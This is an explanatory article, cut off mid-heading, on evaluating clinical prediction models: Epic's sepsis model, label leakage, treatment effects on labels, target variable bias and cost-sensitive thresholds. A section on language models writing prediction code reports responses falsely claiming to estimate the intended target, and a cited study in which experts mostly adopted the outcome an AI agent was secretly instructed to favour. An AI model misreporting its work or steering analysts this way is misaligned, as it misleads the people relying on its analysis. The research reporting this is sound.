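Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. Many hospitals therefore run software that recalculates every patient's risk several times an hour and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold.

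An alert is most useful before doctors suspect sepsis. A success criterion for sepsis alerts therefore has to specify which of a patient's scores count, as well as which patients had sepsis. At one hospital, researchers changed only the period in which they counted scores, and the AUROC of a widely used model fell from 0.87 to 0.47, slightly below chance. The model came from Epic Systems, whose patient record software more than half of US hospitals use.

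### Who had sepsis, and from when

Sepsis has no single test. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* notes that fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count are common signs of sepsis but also occur in other conditions. Karandeep Singh, a researcher at the University of Michigan, says doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards but often not while it is developing.

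Researchers who need labels for thousands of patients can use billing codes, which record the diagnoses a hospital charged for, or apply clinical criteria to the recorded test results, vital signs and treatments. A doctor's review of each patient's records is the preferred standard, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), and automated criteria match it imperfectly. But such reviews would take far too long for studies of this size.

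Three sets of clinical criteria for sepsis are common in the United States. Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024.

| Definition | Main use | What sets the onset time | Visits with sepsis | Median hours from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | Culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 4.1 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Two signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 5.8 |
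| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Earliest of culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 1.7 |

About two and a half times as many cases met the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis as met the SEP-1 definition. Onset times also differ enough between definitions to change whether an alert counts as early. An alert three hours after arrival comes before the typical onset under Sepsis-3 but after it under the Adult Sepsis Event definition.

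### A target taken from bills and doctors' orders

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model adds up weighted facts from a patient's record, including whether the patient has received antibiotics, to give a score from 0 to 100.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic had defined the model's target by counting patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and by setting the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. In effect, Singh said, the model learned to predict only the cases that clinicians had noticed, and to place the onset at the time they noticed.

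Billing practices vary between hospitals and departments, so some of these labels are wrong. Clinicians also miss some cases, which is a more serious problem. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the hospital probably didn't bill for it. Training would then have pushed the model to give a low score to the kind of patient an alert could help most.

Predicting what doctors will do can still be useful. If a model reliably predicted an order for antibiotics several hours ahead, the patient could get them sooner. Whether Epic's model could do this depends on how early its scores rose.

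### The 2021 evaluation and Epic's reply

Singh and colleagues published an independent test of Epic's model in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They used 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

At the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* adds that 60% of the patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics, so doctors were recognising many cases without it.

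In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Epic said a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending doctors and nurses.

A different threshold would not have raised the AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC covers every possible threshold. The best threshold depends on who responds to the alerts and on the consequences of mistakes, but the hospital's choice was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases and delayed alerts. EHRIntelligence reports that in a study of the same model with thresholds of 8 to 10, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold.

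Epic also pointed to 183 patients with sepsis in the Michigan data whom the model would probably have caught and clinicians might otherwise have missed. The model had flagged these patients, and they had not received timely antibiotics. The researchers had cited the same group, which made up 7% of all sepsis cases, as a weakness. The model raised alerts in about 7,000 stays, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly staff can check a patient, which neither figure includes.

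Singh attributed the disagreement to different definitions of sepsis and its onset, and did not call Epic's own analysis wrong. A study at another hospital, cited by Dutta and colleagues, gives this explanation some support. It identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports on a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals. All of these scores were below Epic's range, so differences between hospitals are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

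### The same scores, counted up to three different moments

Most evaluations of sepsis models ignore scores produced after the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues argued in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that this cut-off is too late, because doctors often suspect sepsis and act before the criteria are met. They tested the first Epic model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

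Kamran and colleagues treated four kinds of order as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture, or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. In 84.8% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They then took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, and repeated this with different cut-off times.

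| Scores that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays. When only scores from before the first order were counted, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as random flagging would produce.

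Suppose a patient's score is 4 all morning. At noon a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture. The score rises to 9 at 1 pm, and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 3 pm. With an alert threshold of 6, the model misses this patient if only scores before noon count. It catches the patient if scores up to 3 pm count, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the 1 pm alert.

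### How a doctor's suspicion leaks into the inputs

The 1 pm alert is an example of label leakage, in which a model's inputs include information about the answer that wouldn't be available when a prediction is needed. A doctor may suspect sepsis because a patient seems confused or looks ill, which the model can't observe, and order a blood culture. The order enters the patient's record and predicts sepsis well, because doctors order cultures mainly for patients they think may have a serious infection. The model then raises its score and alerts the doctor who placed the order. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* that the model's data probably encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

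Some leaks become obvious once a hospital uses the model. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical* describes models that take a stay's diagnosis codes as inputs, although hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge. The final codes are therefore unavailable when the model has to predict for a patient still in hospital. A blood culture order, by contrast, is in the record during treatment, so a model that relies on it can keep scoring well in daily use without helping anyone recognise sepsis sooner.

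The way developers assemble training examples can also leak the answer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* warns against using records only up to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, but records of the whole stay for everyone else. A model could then learn that events near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, indicate that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

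Leakage probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. A patient's record also holds less information early in a stay. A typical sepsis patient's record held 22 clinical orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.06 of that drop came from its use of orders.

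Using each patient's highest score also distorts the results, because a longer scoring period gives more chances for a high score. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and the others 86 hours, which favours the model when the whole stay counts. Stopping at the first order puts the model at a disadvantage, because most sepsis patients then have only a few hours of scores. The 0.87 is therefore probably too high, and the 0.47 too low, as a measure of how well the model ranks patients at a given moment.

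### A new model with a new target

Epic released a second version in 2022 and changed the target to the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first version, and that sepsis still had no universally accepted definition. The new model combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' records.

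Wong, Singh and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had adapted the model to its own patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the patients the model caught, the alert came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that the new version relies much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one.

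False alarms were still common. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues also excluded patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases.

The Sepsis-3 definition requires cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having it. The study therefore tests whether the model can anticipate doctors, but not whether it finds cases they would never have recognised. Alerts were also live during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later made a patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals introduced the model, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

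### One model under three definitions

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by hiding the scores from staff. They trained the new version on about 250,000 earlier encounters, using Sepsis-3 as the target, then tested it under each of the three definitions. The table shows results for each definition at the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms.

| Definition used in testing | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before onset |
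|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model had its highest AUROC and gave the longest warning under SEP-1, although its developers had trained it on Sepsis-3. But a larger share of the patients it flagged had sepsis under Sepsis-3. The reason is that this share, called precision, depends on how common the condition is:

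precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)).

Under Sepsis-3, the model caught 82.4% of cases and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the other patients. With a prevalence of 2.9%, that gives a precision of 11.4%. If both rates stayed the same and the prevalence fell to SEP-1's 1.2%, precision would be 4.9%. The model's actual precision under SEP-1 was higher because it was better at distinguishing cases from other patients under that definition. A hospital that compares two products by AUROC or precision therefore needs to check that their developers used the same definition of sepsis.

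Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test using only scores from before doctors' orders, and reported no significant loss of performance. This is less reassuring for Sepsis-3 because they had already set the onset at the culture or antibiotics, which left few later scores to remove. When they instead cut off the scores at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That fall is hard to interpret because precision averaged over all thresholds rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients in the comparison had changed.

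### One score per stay or every score

Most of the results so far come from judging each hospital stay once, by its highest score. But staff may receive many alerts about one patient, some of them days too early. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared scoring each stay once with scoring each prediction. They tested the second Epic model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals.

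When scored once per stay, the sepsis alert had an AUROC of 0.86 and raised about 6 false alarms for every correct one. Tuttle and colleagues then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for every correct one.

They argue that scoring once per stay uses hindsight. For a patient who developed sepsis, this method used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

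The gap is sometimes smaller. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 when they judged every prediction over the next eight hours. Local retraining may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for each hour after admission, so giving higher scores to new arrivals, among whom sepsis was most common, did not raise the result.

Counting one result per stay is reasonable if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay. If each alert interrupts a nurse, every alert should count. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce interruptions, but an early false alarm could then block a later correct alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting repeat alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

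### Epic's response to the 2026 meta-analysis

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent tests of several Epic models. For the sepsis model, the pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). This result depends partly on timing, because the review included only the 0.62 from the 2024 Michigan study and left out the 0.87 and the 0.47.

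In a statement to TechTarget for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said the analysis mostly covered its first-generation models. It pointed to the four-system study of its current sepsis model, and said it already advises customers to test and adapt models locally. The objection is correct for sepsis, since all three studies in the pooled figure tested the first version. But according to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organisations were still using that version in August 2025, while 95 had the new one.

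Neither version's AUROC measures whether alerts help patients, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the first model did not speed up antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues describe another study in which patients' odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after the hospital introduced alerts. They consider that study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff may have started to record milder cases.

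A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, is stronger evidence of benefit. Emergency patients whose alerts were visible to staff received antibiotics significantly faster than those whose alerts were hidden, and had more days alive and out of hospital. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so an alert that arrives after a doctor suspects sepsis may still be useful if it prompts someone else to speed up treatment.

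## Risk with treatment or risk without it

Doctors' actions can change the outcome a system learns to predict, as well as the inputs it uses. If a treatment works, the patients who received it look safer in the records than they would have been without it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which models learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma.

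The models came from a mid-1990s research project to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, reached 0.77. A third method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

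The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they couldn't inspect the networks for similar patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

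Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The model had the highest AUROC of the five methods they compared, so its test score did not reveal the problem.

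It is less clear what the corrected risk should be. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows an edit that sets asthma patients' risk to average, and calls it conservative because their true risk may be higher. Caruana's summary in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* credits their low death rate to quick and aggressive treatment. Patients sent home would lose the aggressive treatment, but some would still benefit from having come to hospital early. Part of the reduction in risk could therefore already exist when the doctor decides whether to admit them, but the death records can't show how much.

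### One group with two risks

In an invented example, 1,000 pneumonia patients share a condition that makes the illness dangerous. Without intensive care 20% of them would die, and with it 5% would. Doctors give intensive care to 900 of them, so 45 of the treated patients and 20 of the 100 untreated ones die. The recorded death rate is therefore 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%. Ordinary pneumonia patients, who don't get intensive care, have a 10% risk of dying.

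A system that predicts the records perfectly ranks the dangerous group below the ordinary patients. If the hospital then sends the whole group home, deaths rise from 65 to 200. When doctors treat a share p of the group, its recorded risk is

5% × p + 20% × (1 − p),

which drops below 10% once p exceeds two-thirds. The more reliably doctors treat these patients, the safer they look.

The two risks are different targets. Let X be a patient's recorded features, and let Y be 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. Let T be 1 if the patient received the treatment and 0 if not. Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have without treatment, which nobody can observe for a patient who was treated.

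- E[Y | X] is the average recorded outcome of patients with features X, given the treatment decisions that doctors actually made. For the dangerous group it is 6.5%.
- E[Y(0) | X] is the average outcome the same patients would have if none of them received the treatment. For the dangerous group it is 20%.

Risk without treatment is counterfactual, because it describes what would have happened under different decisions. Here doctors' decisions change the outcome, whereas in label leakage they get into the model's inputs.

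Each target suits different users. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the unedited pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know what will happen under usual care, while a doctor deciding who can safely go without treatment needs to know the untreated risk.

A doctor with few intensive care beds may need a third quantity, the reduction in risk from treatment, E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X]. This reduction is 15 percentage points for the dangerous group. A patient whose risk is 50% with or without treatment is in more danger but gains nothing from it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) likewise distinguishes tools for finding the riskiest cases from tools for finding the cases most responsive to treatment.

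### Learning from untreated patients

A common remedy is to train only on patients who did not receive the treatment. In the example, 20 of the 100 untreated patients died, which gives the correct 20%. The reasoning has two steps:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The first step assumes that, among patients with the same recorded features, those who went untreated have the same average untreated risk as the whole group. This is true if treatment is unrelated to the untreated outcome once the features are known. The data must also include some untreated patients with each combination of features, so that the system has outcomes to learn from. The second step holds because an untreated patient's recorded outcome is the outcome without treatment.

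Suppose the dangerous group contains 800 sicker patients with an untreated risk of 24% and 200 milder ones with a risk of 4%, which still averages 20%. Doctors can see who is sicker, but the records don't include it. If all 100 untreated patients are milder cases, only 4 of them die, and a system trained on them would learn a risk of 4%. If 45 treated patients die as before, the whole group has 49 deaths, or 4.9%, so training only on untreated patients gives an answer even further from the true 20% than training on everyone. Adding severity to the records would remove this error, but the system still couldn't learn the sicker patients' 24% risk from them, because no sicker patient went untreated.

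*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke risk based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model estimates a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 8%. Stopping the tablets is very unlikely to protect her. The estimate probably falls because doctors prescribed the tablets to people with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model doesn't include. Van Geloven and colleagues expect that a model trained only on people not taking the medication would also put her risk at around 8%.

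Developers sometimes do the opposite and include only treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a form of heart-lung bypass. All 58 included only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

Ignoring treatment can also make a risk score misleading. QRISK3, which doctors in the UK use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, predicts cardiovascular disease over ten years. Its developers did not account for people who started statins during those years. A patient may therefore have a low score because similar people in the data later took the drug that the doctor is now considering.

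Randomised trials avoid the first difficulty because chance decides who gets the treatment. But van Geloven and colleagues note that trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. Developers who use ordinary records need data on whatever influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applied models of risk under preventive treatments to the records of 4 million people in the UK, so the approach can work at scale, but even a large dataset can't make up for a reason for treatment that wasn't recorded.

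Testing has the same difficulty as training. A correct model of untreated risk would predict 20% for the dangerous group, of whom only 6.5% died, so an ordinary test would make it look badly wrong. Testing only on untreated cases can also mislead. Coston and colleagues give the example of child protection hotlines, where staff are more likely to investigate reports about people with a history of abuse. Those cases come with more information, so a model may predict risk better for them than for cases nobody investigated. Coston and colleagues propose testing on both treated and untreated cases by combining a model of outcomes with a model of past decisions.

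A correct estimate helps patients only if it leads to better care. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that clinicians may modify a model's recommendations and that patients may not receive the treatment their doctors intended. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend randomised trials that compare patients' outcomes in hospitals with and without the model.

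### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

Tal argues against equating accuracy with matching labels and applies the point to the pneumonia case. The labels accurately recorded the deaths, but doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death if everyone received the same care, and the model was inaccurate about that.

Tal calls this target specification bias, and better labels can't fully remove it. A developer who has used cost as a proxy for illness can switch to a measure of illness. In the pneumonia case, the label was already the right kind of outcome, death, but it was recorded under the wrong conditions. More records from the same hospital wouldn't expose the error either.

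Tal considers the objection that machine learning isn't meant to predict counterfactuals, so a model that fits reliable labels should count as accurate for the population they came from. He replies that this confuses the target variable with the label, which is only an observable stand-in for it. The disagreement is partly about the word "accurate". An insurer wants to predict recorded deaths, so it could fairly call the pneumonia model accurate. Tal's argument is strongest when developers report a label-matching score to doctors who will use the model to choose treatments.

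Tal takes his proposed alternative from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom that nothing disturbs. No laboratory can achieve that condition, so even the best atomic clocks run at slightly different rates. Metrologists estimate how far each clock departs from the definition and include that uncertainty in its stated accuracy, rather than declaring one clock perfect and judging the others by how well they match it. Tal wants developers to report a medical model's accuracy in the same way, relative to the counterfactual quantity and with a margin for what they don't know.

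This would be harder in medicine. Metrologists can change the density of the atoms in a clock and measure the effect, but a hospital can't withhold intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die. The margin would therefore depend heavily on assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. Someone would also have to define "the same care", since the dangerous group's risk is 5% if everyone gets intensive care and 20% if nobody does. Tal accepts that decision makers have to specify what should stay equal, and that this takes medical knowledge.

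### Five ways a recorded outcome can mislead

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) place the treatment problem in a wider framework. They write Y* for the outcome decision makers care about and Y for the recorded outcome a model predicts. They identify five sources of systematic difference or distortion, which they call "target variable bias".

| Source | What happens | Example |
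|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record is an imperfect measure of the intended outcome | Courts record new arrests, which stand in for new crimes |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Intensive care prevented deaths |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Courts can observe new arrests only among defendants they released |
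| Selection bias | Past decisions left some groups over- or under-represented in the outcome data | A model predicts worse for groups that judges often denied bail |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor acted on a test result that the model never receives |

Measurement error can affect any prediction. The other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone can observe it. A person's estimate of the nutrients in a meal, for instance, doesn't change the meal. Guerdan and colleagues note that laboratory experiments on how people work with AI often use such tasks, while real systems usually inform decisions that do change outcomes. Results from these experiments may therefore generalize poorly to hospitals or courts.

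The framework also shows that whether to predict risk with or without treatment depends on the decision. An organisation that gives extra help to people at high risk needs to know their risk without that help. A bank deciding whether to grant a loan needs to know the risk of default if the applicant gets it.

Guerdan and colleagues divide model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers state how they will estimate Y* from the available records. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict that estimate from the features they'll have when they use it. They can test only the second step on held-out data, because nobody has recorded Y*. Many developers skip the first step by treating Y and Y* as the same. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgment that make this assumption.

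One check they recommend is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier research on child welfare. Developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. In the invented example, a perfect model would identify the 935 patients who survived. About 135 of them survived only because of intensive care, so a hospital that sent them all home based on this prediction would still cause deaths.

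### Language models that choose the target

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write prediction code, which can leave the model to choose what to predict. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would account for the effects of past decisions. The tests covered six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September.

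The requests covered three settings. In child welfare, the intended target was the risk of another report about a child within six months if staff didn't investigate the first one. In healthcare, it was a patient's expected cost without a care-management programme. In employment, it was a jobseeker's expected earnings without a training course. Each request included a description of the data and ten example rows. Zhang and Coston varied how much guidance they added and made 30 separate requests for each combination of model, dataset and prompt.

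Code counted as correct if it used a valid method for estimating the outcome without intervention. It could train only on untreated cases, or include the past decision as an input and set it to "untreated" when predicting. It could also give untreated cases extra weight to stand in for similar treated ones. Another language model graded the answers without running the code. In the main check on the newer models, its verdicts on the code matched a researcher's 104 out of 105 times.

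| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Short description of the intervention and intended use | Earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Short description of the intervention and intended use | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
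| Target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without a hint, success depended heavily on the model. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote correct code in 24 of 30 responses and GPT-6 Astra in none. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because those data are well known in research on cause and effect, so the models may have been trained on similar analyses.

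The low scores are partly due to an ambiguous request. Taken literally, the child welfare prompt called for a model of E[Y | X], since the outcome to predict was the recorded column "re_referred". Only the intended use, to "inform future screening decisions", implied the other target. A careful human analyst might have asked the agency which target it wanted.

How much the error matters in practice also varies. In the healthcare data, only about 0.9% of patients had joined the programme, so average recorded costs would be close to what they would have been without it. In the child welfare data, by contrast, about half the cases had led to an investigation, and Zhang and Coston had generated the data so that investigating lowered the average risk of another report from 30% to 10%.

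The short description also gave the model more help than its name suggests. In child welfare, it included a warning that investigation might have protective effects, and a note that the model could use the past decision in training but the finished system couldn't require it as an input. An analyst would have to notice the problem before writing such a description. The result shows that the newer models can turn a plain-language warning into suitable code, but often don't write such code without the warning.

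Many responses mentioned the problem without fixing it. When the prompt gave no hint, this was true of 57% of the newer models' responses on child welfare, 40% on healthcare and 14% on employment. GPT-6 Astra acknowledged the issue in 28 of its 30 child welfare responses, but its code never addressed it. Some responses were open about the omission, including one on employment that said its model "does not estimate earnings without training".

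Such a warning helps an analyst who reads it, but a false assurance can mislead even a careful reader. When prompts described the setting in plain language, 8.1% of the earlier models' responses claimed to estimate the intended target even though their code or their description of it was wrong. For the newer models, the figure was 0.15%.

Even correct code depends on assumptions. When Zhang and Coston told models to train only on untreated cases, nearly all complied. Only 2.4% of the earlier models' responses with correct code, and 21% of the newer models', named any assumption the method needs. Staff at a real agency may have investigated the most worrying cases for reasons missing from the data, and the same code would then underestimate the risk. The healthcare code would also still predict cost rather than illness.

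Analysts may not catch a bad choice of target. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Some would have selected it anyway, but because the instruction was random, the experts' own preferences are unlikely to explain so high a figure. Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts specify the target and its assumptions themselves, then check which records the code trains on and how it makes predictions. They haven't yet tested whether this advice improves analysts' work.

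## Skin cancer errors counted equally or weighed by harm

Even with the right target and reliable records, developers have to decide how much each kind of mistake should count. Removing a harmless mole leaves a scar, while missing a melanoma, a type of skin cancer, can be fatal. Training software to make as few errors as possible counts the two mistakes equally. MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnosis* (2023) describes a model trained with rewards and penalties that reflected the consequences of each diagnosis. The model caught 79.5% of melanomas, up from 61.4%. But later experiments on other kinds of images suggest that developers can often do as well by training a model in the ordinary way and accounting for the harm of each kind of mistake afterwards.

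### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a mole is a melanoma, C_FN the cost of a missed cancer (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Correct answers cost nothing. The answer "benign" is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The answer "cancer" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. "Cancer" is the cheaper answer when

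(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose a mole has a 20% chance of being a melanoma. If missing a melanoma and removing a harmless mole each count as 1 unit of harm, the threshold for removal is a 50% chance of melanoma. "Benign" is then the better answer, with an expected harm of 0.2, compared with 0.8 for "melanoma". If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The doctor should then remove the mole, even though it is probably harmless, because leaving it has an expected harm of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, while the expected harm of removing it is still 0.8.

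According to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), the essence of cost-sensitive decisions is that it can be best to act as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) traces the idea in medicine to earlier work by Pauker and Kassirer. The costs don't have to be in money, because multiplying both error costs by the same number leaves the decision threshold unchanged.

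### A reward for each diagnosis

In the skin cancer study, published in Nature Medicine, Catarina Barata, Harald Kittler and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a system's answers are scored and it adjusts itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores came from "reward tables", which gave each diagnosis plus or minus points according to its consequences from the doctor's and the patient's perspective.

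An invented reward table shows how this relates to the threshold.

| Model's answer | If the mole is a melanoma | If the mole is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | +5 | −1 |
| Harmless | −4 | 0 |

For the mole with a 20% risk, "melanoma" scores 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 points on average, and "harmless" scores 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8. The choice depends only on the differences within each column. The right answer scores 9 points more than the wrong one for a melanoma and 1 point more for a harmless mole, so the threshold is again 10%.

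Elkan warns that people who write such tables often measure gains and losses from different starting points. Suppose a dermatologist thinks that catching a melanoma is worth 9 points more than missing it, and enters +9 for a catch and −9 for a miss. This counts the same benefit twice, so the difference becomes 18 points and the threshold falls to about 5%.

Real tables are also larger than this one. A model that chooses among seven diagnoses can make 42 kinds of mistake, since it can confuse each condition with six others. The rule is still to calculate the expected harm of each possible answer and choose the answer with the lowest.

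Sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, rose from 79.4% to 87.1% with the reward tables. Neither this gain nor the one for melanoma shows how many more harmless moles the model flagged, since a model that called every mole a melanoma would have a melanoma sensitivity of 100%.

The results for doctors are more informative. MedUni Vienna reports that the model increased dermatologists' rate of correct diagnoses by 12%, and that their rate of optimal management and treatment decisions rose from 57.4% to 65.3%. A doctor who just removed more moles would be unlikely to improve on both measures. But any accurate model might improve dermatologists' decisions, so these figures alone don't isolate the effect of the rewards.

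### Moving the threshold on an existing model

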